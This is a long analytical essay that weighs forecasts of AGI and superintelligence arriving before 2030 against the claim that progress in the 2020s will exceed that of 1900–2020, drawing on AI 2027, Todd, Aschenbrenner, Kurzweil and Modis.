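# Will AGI and superintelligence arrive in the 2020s, and will this decade's technological progress exceed that of 1900–2020?

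## What is being predicted, and what would count as coming true

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do almost all cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. Superintelligence, or ASI, is AI far better than the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task. Neither term has an official definition, and both were speculative for most of the history of computing, until large language models (neural networks that learn from vast amounts of text) began in the 2020s to write software, prove theorems and carry out long computer tasks with little supervision. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three leading AI companies, now describe AGI as a few years away or less. *Will we have AGI by 2030?* (last updated in October 2026), an article from the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, quotes all three saying this.

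The arrival claim is that AGI and superintelligence will both exist before 2030. The progress claim is that technology will advance more in the 2020s than it did from 1900 to 2020, a period that produced the aeroplane, antibiotics, nuclear power, the transistor and the internet. People sometimes treat the two as one claim, but they need different evidence, and the arrival claim could come true even if the progress claim does not.

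### Why arrival does not guarantee the progress

Suppose a laboratory builds the first AGI in June 2029 and a superintelligence that December. The prediction that both arrive in the 2020s would be true, but the prediction that this decade's technological progress exceeds that of 1900–2020 would almost certainly be false, because the new systems would have had little time to invent anything and none of their inventions would have left the laboratory.

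Rough arithmetic shows how much the timing of any acceleration matters. If the average yearly advance between 1900 and 2020 counts as one unit, the whole period is worth 120. About three years of the 2020s remain. If the seven years from 2020 to 2026 went at the old average pace, the last three must supply 113 units to match that total, or nearly 38 a year. If those seven years went three times as fast, the last three must still supply 33 a year. If the acceleration starts only in January 2029, that one year must supply about a century's worth of progress at the old pace. Progress does not really come in such units, and economists have several rival ways of measuring it, but on any of them a late acceleration leaves very little time to match the earlier period.

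The progress claim could in principle come true without AGI, if narrower tools sped up every branch of engineering. But the usual argument for it depends on AGI. That makes it much harder to satisfy than the claim about AGI's arrival, because AGI would have to arrive early and the rest of the world would then have to respond extraordinarily fast.

The claim that AGI and superintelligence will arrive in the 2020s concerns only when the capabilities first exist. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, distinguishes when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when people use it widely and from when it measurably changes productivity, jobs or the balance of power. These stages can be decades apart. When American factories took up electricity, productivity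 gains across whole sectors came two to four decades after the first adoption. The gap may be shorter for AI, because software spreads faster (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months) and a sufficiently capable AI might help with its own roll-out. Still, a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on work until 2045 can both be right. The arrival claim could even come true without the public knowing, since the developer would see the system first and, as Sarma and colleagues note, laboratory tests may not settle whether it has the broad abilities in question.

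Prominent forecasters tend to make the two claims separately, and when they predict an upheaval in technology, they usually date it to a period other than the 2020s. 80,000 Hours first makes a case for AGI by 2030, then says that sufficiently widespread automation, including robots, could bring a century of scientific progress in a decade. That decade would start when the automation does. If it started in January 2028 and progress were even, the 2020s would get twenty years' worth from it, plus whatever the previous eight years had produced, which is far short of 120. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a widely read scenario of how superhuman AI might develop, predicts that the impact of superhuman AI over the next decade will exceed that of the Industrial Revolution. It was published in April 2025, so that decade runs to 2035, and the prediction is about impact on society,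 not technological progress. Someone could accept both forecasts and still reject the claim that progress in the 2020s will exceed that of 1900–2020.

### Definitions that move the date

Forecasts in a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues depended heavily on how the question was worded. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecasting model from the group behind *AI 2027*, cites two of the survey's results. The median forecast was 2047 for when unaided machines would outperform humans in every possible task, and 2116 for when all human occupations would become fully automatable. A machine that beats people at every task could presumably do every job, so the second date should not be later. Sarma and colleagues read full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as ability, which would account for some of the gap, but "automatable" refers only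 to what could be done. Most of the 69-year gap probably reflects how people react to the phrasing, which makes it hard to rely on either date.

Definitions of AGI differ in how they would be tested. Those based on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored problems, are the easiest to check. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed one that draws on the psychology of human intelligence. It splits cognition into ten domains, such as reasoning, memory and perception, and gives each AI system a percentage. GPT-4 got 27% and GPT-5 got 57%, with long-term memory among the weakest areas. Forecasting sites such as Metaculus, where the public predicts future events, also have to specify exactly what will count as AGI. Sarma and colleagues judge that Metaculus's criteria set a lower bar than many common definitions. Part of the gap between the site's estimate of about 2033, as of early 2026,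 and the survey's 2047 therefore comes from different definitions of AGI. A system may pass any such test and still be unable to hold down a job.

A test based on work avoids that weakness but is very hard to run. The AI Futures Project has largely replaced the term AGI with a sequence of milestones, and its nearest equivalent is "top-human-expert-dominating AI", or TED-AI. The first two milestones concern AI research, because the group expects AI that can do this research to bring about the rest.

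| Milestone | Meaning | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | AI can replace an AI company's entire coding staff | With all human coders gone, the company's project moves as fast as it would with human coders and no AI, using at most 5% of its computing power for the purpose |
| Superhuman AI researcher | AI can do all of the research, and human researchers become obsolete | AI chooses and interprets experiments as well as a staff made up entirely of people as good as the best researcher, on 1% of the computing power |
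| TED-AI | AI at least matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | With a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States |
| Superintelligence | AI is far beyond the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks | It could do those same jobs, and stands twice as far above the best human as the best human stands above the median professional |

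To go from coder to researcher, an AI needs what the group calls research taste, the skill of picking directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. A company with an automated coder can carry out its ideas faster, but people still supply the ideas. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines the researcher milestone as roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers and keep the AI than have the best human researchers in the world and no AI.

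TED-AI is a more demanding target than AGI in the ordinary sense. A system that did almost all cognitive work as well as skilled people, but not as well as the best accountants, lawyers and programmers, would fall short of TED-AI. The test is lenient in other ways. It excludes manual work, and it depends on what the system could do if it were introduced into the present day, so no employer has to have replaced anyone. The system also doesn't have to do all of the jobs at once. It only has to be able to do any tenth of them using half of the country's AI computing power.

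The definition of superintelligence sounds more exact than it is. For AI researchers the group measures the gap in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread within a population, and the rule for superintelligence has the same form:

$$s_{\text{ASI}} - s_{\text{best}} = 2\,(s_{\text{best}} - s_{\text{median}})$$

If the best human is four standard deviations above the median, a superintelligence must be twelve above it. No human is near that level, so there is no one to calibrate a test against. The "median professional" is also hypothetical, defined as the median performer if everyone who took the SAT, the American college entrance exam, had trained for the job. People would more likely recognize a superintelligence by its achievements than by a test score.

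The arrival claim requires superintelligence as well as AGI, so the time between them matters. In December 2025 Eli Lifland, who helped create the model, gave a 60% chance that going from an automated coder to superintelligence would take less than three years, and a 30% chance that it would take less than one. By his estimates, the arrival claim would have about a 60% chance of coming true if an automated coder arrived at the start of 2027, and about a 30% chance if it arrived at the start of 2029.

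### Whether AGI is already here

Some people in the industry say that AGI, half of the arrival claim, is already here. OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended his remarks at the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026) reports that Brockman also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and, when a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, described it as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft had once used AGI as a legal trigger, but by then the term no longer had legal force. Brockman was more direct in Thompson's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (2026), published the next day: "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, then said that AGI had arrived.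 *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), by the AGI Society, a society of researchers in the field, points out that neither man named a definition or a test.

On 17 September 2026, Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* quoted replies from two people who had worked on AGI long before it was popular. Joscha Bach said that a truly intelligent system would not need to take in the entire internet or use so much computing power on simple questions. Ben Goertzel, who had been using Astra, said that it did nothing he could not do himself, only faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. Bach's objection is about how a system learns, which does not matter under a definition based on the work it can do. Nor does it rule out AGI that Astra only does what Goertzel can do, since AGI only has to match skilled people. The lack of creativity does count against it, if it is real, because a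 good deal of cognitive work depends on creativity.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that AGI arrived with language models, as he and Peter Norvig had argued in a 2023 essay. That would make the September announcement years late. Agüera y Arcas distinguishes how general a system is from how capable it is. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were barely articulate but general, because there was no fixed list of things one could ask of them. This use of the term is coherent, and perhaps closer to what "general" ought to mean, but it implies that AGI is already here and only superintelligence is left to predict.

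If AGI means a system that can do almost all cognitive work, nobody has shown that it exists. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments that come without instructions, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in one that preserved its reasoning between requests, but the test's makers warn that even a perfect score would not prove AGI. Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of the field, answered Huang with a stricter standard that he and Miles Brundage had proposed, under which a system must complete at least eight of ten very different tasks. The most telling evidence is that Lifland and colleagues, who expect AGI soon, still treated TED-AI as a future system two months after Astra's release, and gave it a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

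### Probability, median and mode

A serious forecast of AGI is a spread of probabilities over dates, which forecasters call a timeline. Any single year that gets into a headline is a summary of that spread, and different summaries of the same timeline can be years apart. Here is an invented example, from the standpoint of December 2026:

| Year AGI arrives | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
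| 2027 | 20% | 20% |
| 2028 | 15% | 35% |
| 2029 | 12% | 47% |
| 2030 | 10% | 57% |
| 2031 | 8% | 65% |
| Later or never | 35% | 100% |

The mode, the single most likely year, is 2027. The median, the date by which the chance of AGI reaches one half, falls in 2030. A forecaster with this timeline can truthfully call 2027 the most likely year while believing that AGI will probably not arrive before 2030. The median is later than the mode because AGI could arrive only a little before 2027 but decades after it.

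Such a timeline also shifts as years pass without AGI. If 2027 passes without it and the forecaster learns nothing else, the remaining 80% of the probability is rescaled to 100%. The mode then moves to 2028 and the median to 2031, and the chance of AGI before 2030 drops from 47% to 34%. Consistent probabilities therefore require some slippage, though a forecaster whose dates slip by a year each year may be making a mistake.

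*AI 2027* is the best-known example of this confusion. Many readers took the title as a confident date. In November 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note saying that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were somewhat later. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives the median for AGI at publication as 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland. It also criticizes several newspapers for comparing the old mode with newer medians or model outputs and reporting the difference as a delay. Kokotajlo's median did move later, from 2028 to the end of 2030, but measuring from the 2027 mode overstates the change by a year.

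Many forecasts are also conditional. Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. Anyone who thinks a substantial slowdown is a real possibility should therefore set their unconditional chance of AGI before 2028 lower than any figure they accept from that forecast.

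## The case that AGI and superintelligence will arrive before 2030

People who expect both AGI and superintelligence this decade reason mainly from trends. The computing power and research effort going into AI have grown very fast for more than a decade, and AI systems have become steadily more capable as a result. If this growth lasts about three more years, they expect it to produce AI that can do AI research, and they expect that AI to produce superintelligence soon afterwards. The past growth is well documented, but the claim that further growth will produce the abilities that matter is an extrapolation. The last step, from automated research to superintelligence within a year or so, rests mostly on assumption, because nobody has seen it happen.

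### Four ways to make a model better

In his 80,000 Hours article, Benjamin Todd traces recent progress to four drivers, the oldest of which is pretraining. During pretraining, a neural network predicts missing parts of trillions of pieces of text, mostly from the internet. After each prediction, the training program adjusts the network's internal numbers to improve its predictions slightly. More computation allows a larger network and more text, so the network learns subtler patterns. By 2020 researchers had found that the gains follow regular curves, known as scaling laws, in which each tenfold increase in computation cuts the prediction error by a roughly constant amount. When OpenAI put 100,000 times more computation into a coding model, the model solved steadily harder problems that had not been in its training data.

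Reinforcement learning, the next driver, teaches the network to reason. The model gets a problem with a checkable answer and writes out a chain of steps. If the answer is right, the training program makes that kind of reasoning more likely. Before 2023 this hardly worked, because models made too many errors to reach right answers. In 2024 OpenAI used it to turn GPT-4o into o1. In 2023, GPT-4 had done little better than random guessing on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions that non-experts struggle to answer even with Google. According to Todd, o1 scored 70%, about the same as people with doctorates in the field. Correct solutions also serve as training data for the next model, which eases the shortage of human-written text.

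The effect shows up in models with much the same pretraining. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal index of capability. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet predicted text almost equally well after pretraining but scored 130, 133 and 140. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its o3 but scored lower, at 137 compared with 149. The test set-ups differed somewhat, so the exact gaps mean little, but the pattern fits Todd's account.

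A model can also give better answers by thinking for longer. When OpenAI let o1 think for up to 100 times longer than normal, its accuracy on coding problems kept rising. Todd estimates that GPT-4o could usefully think for about a minute and o1 for the equivalent of an hour. The AI agents that solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics in 2026 wrote over 100 billion tokens (word fragments) in the process, which he equates to about a thousand years of human thought. Developers can then train a new model to immediately give the answers that the old one reached slowly, let the new model think for longer, and repeat the process. DeepMind used essentially this method to make its AlphaZero program superhuman at the board game Go.

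The last of the four is agent tools, or "scaffolding". Programmers give a reasoning model memory and access to software, and run it in a loop in which it plans, acts, records the result and revises the plan. Small gains in reliability at each step greatly increase an agent's chance of finishing a long task. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete a twenty-step task about 12% of the time, but at 99% per step it will succeed about 82% of the time. This helps explain why many people mocked agents in 2025 but software engineers found them extremely useful a few months later.

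These drivers cannot all keep up their recent pace. In 2024 reinforcement learning took a tiny share of training computation, so companies could expand it much faster than the total. It now takes the majority, so it can grow only about as fast as the total. Pretraining runs have also grown more slowly since companies found better uses for the computation. Todd replies that a new driver has appeared every year or two, because researchers look for one when an old one fades, and he expects at least one more by 2030. *Superintelligent AI is possible in the 2020s*, an essay from 2024, similarly argues that if text runs out, developers can use video, then machine-made data, then methods that learn more from less data. This is a reasonable bet, but it generalizes from a handful of cases.

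The same essay points to the human brain as proof that general intelligence is physically possible. Estimates of the brain's computation run from $10^{12}$ to $10^{28}$ operations a second, and the supercomputers of 2024 performed about $10^{18}$. Present hardware may therefore already be enough or far too little, and either way the comparison gives no date for AGI.

### The effective-compute arithmetic

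Effective compute is the computation that goes into training multiplied by gains in the efficiency of algorithms. Todd puts growth in training computation at about fourfold a year. Better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given level of performance tenfold every two years, or slightly more than threefold a year. If both trends hold for the roughly three years left in the decade, the result is

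$$(4 \times 3)^3 = 12^3 = 1{,}728.$$

Of that, extra computation supplies a factor of 64 and better algorithms a factor of 27.

Todd estimates that effective compute grew about 300,000-fold between GPT-2, which in 2019 could just about stay on topic for a couple of paragraphs, and GPT-4, which in 2023 beat most high-school students at college entrance exams. Each time effective compute is multiplied by a given factor, ability seems to improve by a similar amount, so increases should be compared on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, the projected 1,728-fold increase is about three-fifths as large as the 300,000-fold one. Models at the end of 2029 would therefore be ahead of today's by a bit more than half of the GPT-2-to-GPT-4 leap, plus any gains from longer thinking and better agent tools.

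Scaling laws describe a model's error in predicting text, which is more loosely linked to useful work, and no formula converts that error into the abilities a job requires. METR, a research organization that measures AI abilities, estimated that the prediction error of OpenAI's models has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Gains in the models' measured abilities have not sped up as much, and researchers disagree on why, according to Radar Digital.

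The split between computation and algorithms is also in doubt. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. He also writes that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than $10^{26}$ operations. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 took about $2 \times 10^{25}$, so most of the 2026 Claude models used less than five times as much computation as GPT-4. Fourfold annual growth over three years would have meant 64 times as much.

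That comparison does not cover everything Anthropic built. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, backslashN (2026) relays a clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning, and Vladimir Nesov replies that "most" still allows for the largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company's total spending on computing rose from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of nearly $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but much of the increase presumably went to serving customers and running experiments.

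On balance, Kaplan's figures help the case for early arrival. Models improved rapidly without the growth in training runs that the arithmetic assumes, which suggests that algorithms improved more than threefold a year. Much larger runs are also still possible. But computation and algorithms may not be independent factors that can be multiplied together. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new algorithms help much only in large training runs. In his invented example, a method gives a 1.1-fold gain at $10^{20}$ operations and a fourfold gain at $10^{25}$. For such algorithms, slower growth in computation also means smaller gains. Kaplan still ranks computing power as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since researchers need it to test their ideas.

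### From present trends to AGI

Because effective compute is hard to translate into ability, forecasters also extend trends in what AI can do. The best-known trend is in the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. By September 2026, the best models could do three-hour tasks on METR's software and research problems 80% of the time. Todd reports that this length has doubled about every four months since 2024. If that pace continues, AI would reach tasks that take a working month, or roughly 170 hours, after about six more doublings, in the late summer of 2028. It would reach tasks that take a working year, or 2,000 hours, after more than nine doublings, in about October 2029.

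Todd thinks a system that can do month-long tasks might be nearly as productive as a human machine-learning engineer. One that can do year-long coding tasks could probably also handle messier office work lasting days or weeks, which he describes as close to AGI. On this trend alone, something like AGI would arrive at the very end of the decade, leaving no time for superintelligence, so progress would have to speed up for both to exist before 2030.

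Extrapolating revenue gives a similar date. Leading AI companies earn around $100 billion a year in revenue, which has more than tripled annually for over four years. At that rate it would reach $10 trillion around 2030. Todd argues that systems earning that much would be close to doing most remote work, since $10 trillion is just under a tenth of the world's output and white-collar wages are about a quarter. He admits that the threshold is a guess to the nearest factor of ten. Revenue is harder to game than a benchmark because customers have to pay. But it can keep tripling only if AI keeps becoming useful for new kinds of work, and the forecast is supposed to establish whether it will.

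The AI Futures Project looks instead at trends in AI research. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they stopped relying on time horizons because nobody knows what task length would let a company replace its coders, or whether any finite length would. They now prefer to estimate how much AI speeds up a company's engineers and extend that trend. By November, Lifland and colleagues had extended several such trends to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher, a system that makes human researchers obsolete, would arrive. A straight-line extension of recent gains in research taste gives July or September 2027, depending on whether it allows for uncertainty in the model's parameters. The share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated gives late 2027, and staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up give mid-2028.

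None of those three lines allows for further acceleration, so progress could be faster than they imply. They agree to within about a year, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because they rely heavily on data from one company, and partly on what its employees believe about their own productivity.

### From AGI to superintelligence

*AI 2027* gives the most detailed account of how the speed-up might happen. Kokotajlo and colleagues imagine a company, OpenBrain, that trains its models mainly to help with AI research. They measure the effect with a multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means that OpenBrain makes as much progress on algorithms in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI.

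| Date in the scenario | System | What it can do | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | Solves well-specified coding problems very fast but fails at long projects | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | Builds and runs experiments almost as well as the top human experts, but three-quarters of OpenBrain's scientists have better research taste | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | Does any coding task that the company's best engineer can do, much faster and more cheaply | 4 |

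By March OpenBrain is running 200,000 copies of Agent-3, a workforce equal to 50,000 of the best human coders working at thirty times human speed. Research goes only four times as fast as it would without AI, because extra coding brings diminishing returns and other parts of the work limit its speed. The company keeps its engineers to manage the AIs. Research taste has proved hard to train, because it takes a long time to find out whether a research decision was good.

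OpenBrain then uses its new coders to work on that weakness. They build training environments in which thousands of copies of the AI share some chips and work together on a research problem, earning higher scores for more impressive results. The AI's research taste improves, later systems take over the research itself, and by the end of 2027 AI surpasses all humans at all tasks.

Up to the end of 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues mostly extend straight-line trends in computation, algorithms and benchmark scores. From 2027, AI's own contribution changes these trends, and the researchers call the result much less predictable, saying that the events of that year could plausibly go five times faster or slower. At the slower pace, the change that takes one year in their scenario would take five, and superintelligence would arrive around the start of 2032. A pace that the best-known proponents of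 arrival before 2030 consider plausible would therefore make that forecast wrong. Scott Alexander, one of the scenario's co-authors, suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers treat the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast outcome.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made a similar argument in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He estimated that increases in computation and improvements in algorithms each contributed roughly threefold growth a year, or about tenfold together, close to Todd's twelvefold. He also counted gains from "unhobbling", his word for changes such as reasoning, tools and memory that let a model use abilities it already has. Over the four years to 2027, these gains would amount to another leap like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and he concluded that models able to do the work of an AI researcher were strikingly plausible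 by then.

Companies could then run the equivalent of many millions of such researchers day and night. Aschenbrenner estimated that they might fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less, a 100,000-fold gain nearly as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. He acknowledged that the chips needed for experiments would not multiply along with the researchers, but argued that automated researchers would get more out of each experiment by thinking harder beforehand and making fewer mistakes. He also expected ideas to become harder to find, but thought that so large an increase in research effort would more than make up for it.

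Both accounts assume that skill at coding can turn into skill at choosing research directions, and that a shortage of experiments will slow automated researchers but not stop them. They also assume that AI that excels at AI research will soon excel at everything else. But many of the tasks a superintelligence must master can't be scored as quickly as coding problems, and Todd concedes that AI may need years of real-world data to learn some of them. A system could surpass every human AI researcher in 2028 and still have worse judgement than the best surgeons, negotiators or diplomats for the rest of the decade.

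Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI now makes overall progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as it used to be, which would put reality five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario on that measure. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if this acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The estimate is good evidence that AI already helps to build better AI, but it does not settle whether each round of improvement will make the next one faster, which the short timelines depend on.

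### By about 2030, or more slowly

Part of the case for this decade is Todd's argument that computing power and research staff cannot keep growing at their present rates much past 2030. A cluster that could train a model with 100 times the computation used for GPT-4 costs tens of billions of dollars, and a further hundredfold increase would cost trillions. Even if the money were available, limits on chip manufacturing might hold growth in computing power to about 50% a year. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025, and no company can grow tenfold many more times before it runs out of talented people to hire. Each discovery also makes the next one harder, so a steady pace of progress needs an ever larger workforce.

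If computation slowed to 1.5-fold growth a year while algorithms kept improving threefold, effective compute would grow 4.5-fold a year instead of twelvefold, and progress that now takes two years would take more than three. Todd thinks the same progress could take five to seven years if algorithms also slowed for lack of people and experiments. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, also expect growth in training computation and human research labour to slow, leaving aside the effect of AI that does the research.

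Todd concludes that either AI becomes good enough to pay for its own expansion and do its own research by about then, or progress slows and AGI probably arrives in the 2030s or later. The yearly chance of reaching AGI would then be unusually high now and would fall once growth in the inputs slows. Aschenbrenner reached the same conclusion in 2024, arguing that the jump in AI spending can happen only once.

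This argument is about how the chance of AGI changes over time, and does not by itself make AGI before 2030 likely. Someone who thinks current methods will never master ill-defined work can accept every premise and still expect progress to slow. Todd also places the turning point between 2028 and 2032, and three of those five years fall outside the 2020s. If Kaplan is right about algorithms, a chip shortage might slow progress less than Todd expects, which would raise the chance of AGI in the early 2030s as well as before 2030.

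Proponents give more modest odds than their argument might suggest. Todd puts roughly 40% on AI with transformative effects arriving within the next few years, 30% on its arriving later but before 2036, and 30% on everything else, and he says these figures can move by 25 percentage points depending on the day. He considers anything below 10% for AGI before 2030 clearly overconfident. *Superintelligent AI is possible in the 2020s* gives even odds of AGI by the end of 2029, but doesn't reach even odds of superintelligence until 2032.

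## The case that progress this decade will exceed that of 1900–2020

There are two main arguments for the progress claim. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist, holds that technology has always been accelerating, so fast that a single decade can eventually bring more progress than the whole century before it. The other argument is that progress will break from its past trend once AI can do research, because AI will add so much effort that a century of progress will fit into about ten years. Only Kurzweil's argument is about calendar dates, so the other can't establish the progress claim without a forecast of when AI will arrive.

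### A rate that doubles every ten years

Kurzweil made his case in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) and expanded it in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He argues that people build each generation of tools with the previous one, so each advance brings the next one sooner. Any single technology slows down as it nears its limits, until a different approach replaces it, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes. Kurzweil calls such a change a paradigm shift. He treats the rate of these shifts as the overall rate of technical progress, and estimates that it doubles about every decade.

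For computing he gives a small mathematical model. The power of computers, $V$, is proportional to what people know about building them, $W$, and that knowledge grows in proportion to the power of the computers:

$$V = c_1 W, \qquad \frac{dW}{dt} = c_2 V \quad\Rightarrow\quad W \propto e^{c_1 c_2 t}$$

The result is exponential growth, and Kurzweil gets even faster growth by assuming that spending on computers also grows. The exponential result depends mostly on the second assumption, that a computer twice as powerful adds knowledge twice as fast, however much people have already discovered. If discoveries get harder to make as knowledge accumulates, exponential growth no longer follows.

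Suppose, though, that the rate of progress really does double every $T$ years. Set the rate in 1900 to 1, so that $t$ years later it is $2^{t/T}$. Progress over a period is the area under this curve:

$$\int_a^b 2^{t/T}\,dt = \frac{T}{\ln 2}\left(2^{b/T} - 2^{a/T}\right)$$

The years 1900–2020 run from $t = 0$ to $t = 120$, and the 2020s from $t = 120$ to $t = 130$. Dividing the second area by the first gives the ratio of progress in the 2020s to progress in 1900–2020:

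$$R = \frac{2^{130/T} - 2^{120/T}}{2^{120/T} - 1} = \frac{2^{10/T} - 1}{1 - 2^{-120/T}}$$

| Doubling time of the rate of progress | Progress in the 2020s, relative to 1900–2020 |
|---|---|
| 5 years | 3.0 |
| 8 years | 1.4 |
| 10 years | 1.0 |
| 12 years | 0.8 |
| 20 years | 0.4 |
| Rate never changes | 0.08 |

If the rate of progress doubles every ten years, as Kurzweil proposes, the 2020s will bring more progress than 1900–2020, by about one part in four thousand. He illustrates doubling with a story about the inventor of chess, who asks for one grain of rice on the first square of the board, two on the second, four on the third and so on. Each square holds one grain more than all the earlier squares together. If the first decade of the 1900s counts as one grain, the twelve decades from 1900 to 2020 total 4,095 grains and the 2020s add 4,096.

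That makes the law easier to doubt, because it should also apply to earlier decades, so the 1970s should have brought more progress than the period from 1850 to 1970. The 1970s brought the microprocessor and genetic engineering, but the previous 120 years brought the telephone, electric light, the car, the aeroplane, antibiotics, nuclear power, the transistor and the Moon landing. Kurzweil could reply that the doubling time used to be longer, since he thinks the acceleration is itself speeding up. But if the rate of progress rose more slowly to its present level, more progress took place before 2020, and the 2020s would have to produce more to exceed it.

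Kurzweil's own figures give conflicting answers. In the 2001 essay he writes that the twentieth century contained about 25 years of progress at the rate of 2000, and in *Reinventing humanity*, a later article, he reduces that to about 20. A steady ten-year doubling would give only 14, so he must have assumed a slower acceleration for much of the century. If the rate then doubled every ten years after 2000, the next two decades would add 43 years' worth of progress and the 2020s another 58. The 2020s would therefore produce 0.85 or 0.91 times the progress of 1900–2020, depending on which figure for the twentieth century one uses, and the progress claim narrowly fails. But the 2001 essay also predicts a century of progress, at the 2000 rate, in 25 calendar years. That takes a doubling time of about seven and a half years, which raises the ratio to about 1.3. Kurzweil was giving round numbers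 and didn't intend them for this comparison. Still, a difference of two or three years in the doubling time determines whether the claim is true, so his law supports it only if someone can measure the doubling time that precisely.

### What Kurzweil counted

Kurzweil has two kinds of evidence. The first is measured trends, mostly in information technology. He plotted the speed per thousand dollars of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, and found that it doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from then until 1966, and every year by the time he was writing. He found similar growth in computer memory, communications, DNA sequencing and the number of machines on the internet.

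These trends are real, but they cover only part of technology. *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, on the forum LessWrong, argues that Kurzweil seems to have cherry-picked his examples and leaves out the many technologies that break his law. Passenger aircraft, for example, fly no faster than they did in 1970. Using other measures, the physicist Jonathan Huebner concluded that the rate of innovation peaked in 1873 or 1916, depending on the measure. Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick* cites him but is no more sympathetic to him than to Kurzweil.

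To cover technology as a whole, Kurzweil relies on lists of milestones, from the first living cells through fire and the wheel to the World Wide Web. The gaps between them shrink from billions of years to a few years. In 2005 Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* extended one of his charts and found that the Singularity, Kurzweil's name for change too rapid for unaided humans to follow, should be about to happen rather than forty years away. Kurzweil replied that nobody can validly extend a chart on which both axes are logarithmic. He went further in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* (2006), writing that the graphs' only purpose was to show that there had been acceleration. This answers the magazine, but it also means that the milestone charts can't be used to calculate a doubling time, which the progress claim needs. He does think that a chart with ordinary calendar time on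 one axis can be extended, as long as new technologies are available to continue the trend.

The milestones may not follow an exponential curve. *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, a re-analysis in the *Journal of Big History*, finds that they follow a hyperbola instead. Unlike an exponential curve, which has a constant doubling time, a hyperbola doubles faster and faster until it reaches infinity at a definite date. Nothing in the real world can become infinite, so a hyperbolic trend has to break at some point, which can't be predicted from the milestones.

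Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster whose milestones Kurzweil drew on, thinks the acceleration is ending. His latest list, in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (2026), has fourteen entries, and he admits that choosing them is subjective. The last four are:

- modern physics together with electricity, radio, the car and the aeroplane, which he dates to 1903
- nuclear energy, the structure of DNA and the transistor, in 1949
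- the internet and genome sequencing, in 1995
- AI, big data and social media, in 2023

Modis treats the milestones as equally important. The gaps between these four are 46, 46 and 28 years. If the rate of progress had doubled every decade, the second gap would have been about ten years, and something from the late 1950s would have taken the internet's place on the list. Splitting "nuclear energy, DNA and the transistor" into three milestones would give a faster pace. All such lists have this problem, because whoever draws one up decides how finely to divide the recent past.

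Modis's own forecast has the same weakness. He fits a bell-shaped curve to the first thirteen milestones and concludes that change is close to its peak, and that the next cluster will come around 2050 and add less than AI did. The fit looks excellent, but the curve has three adjustable constants, and the thirteen points are hand-picked and plotted by their order in the list instead of their dates. The method also has a poor forecasting record. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, he reported that an exponential trend would have produced milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that none had appeared. His preferred curve put the next one at about 2033. He now dates the AI milestone to 2023, though on a different list, which is later than the exponential trend predicted and about ten years earlier than his preferred curve did.

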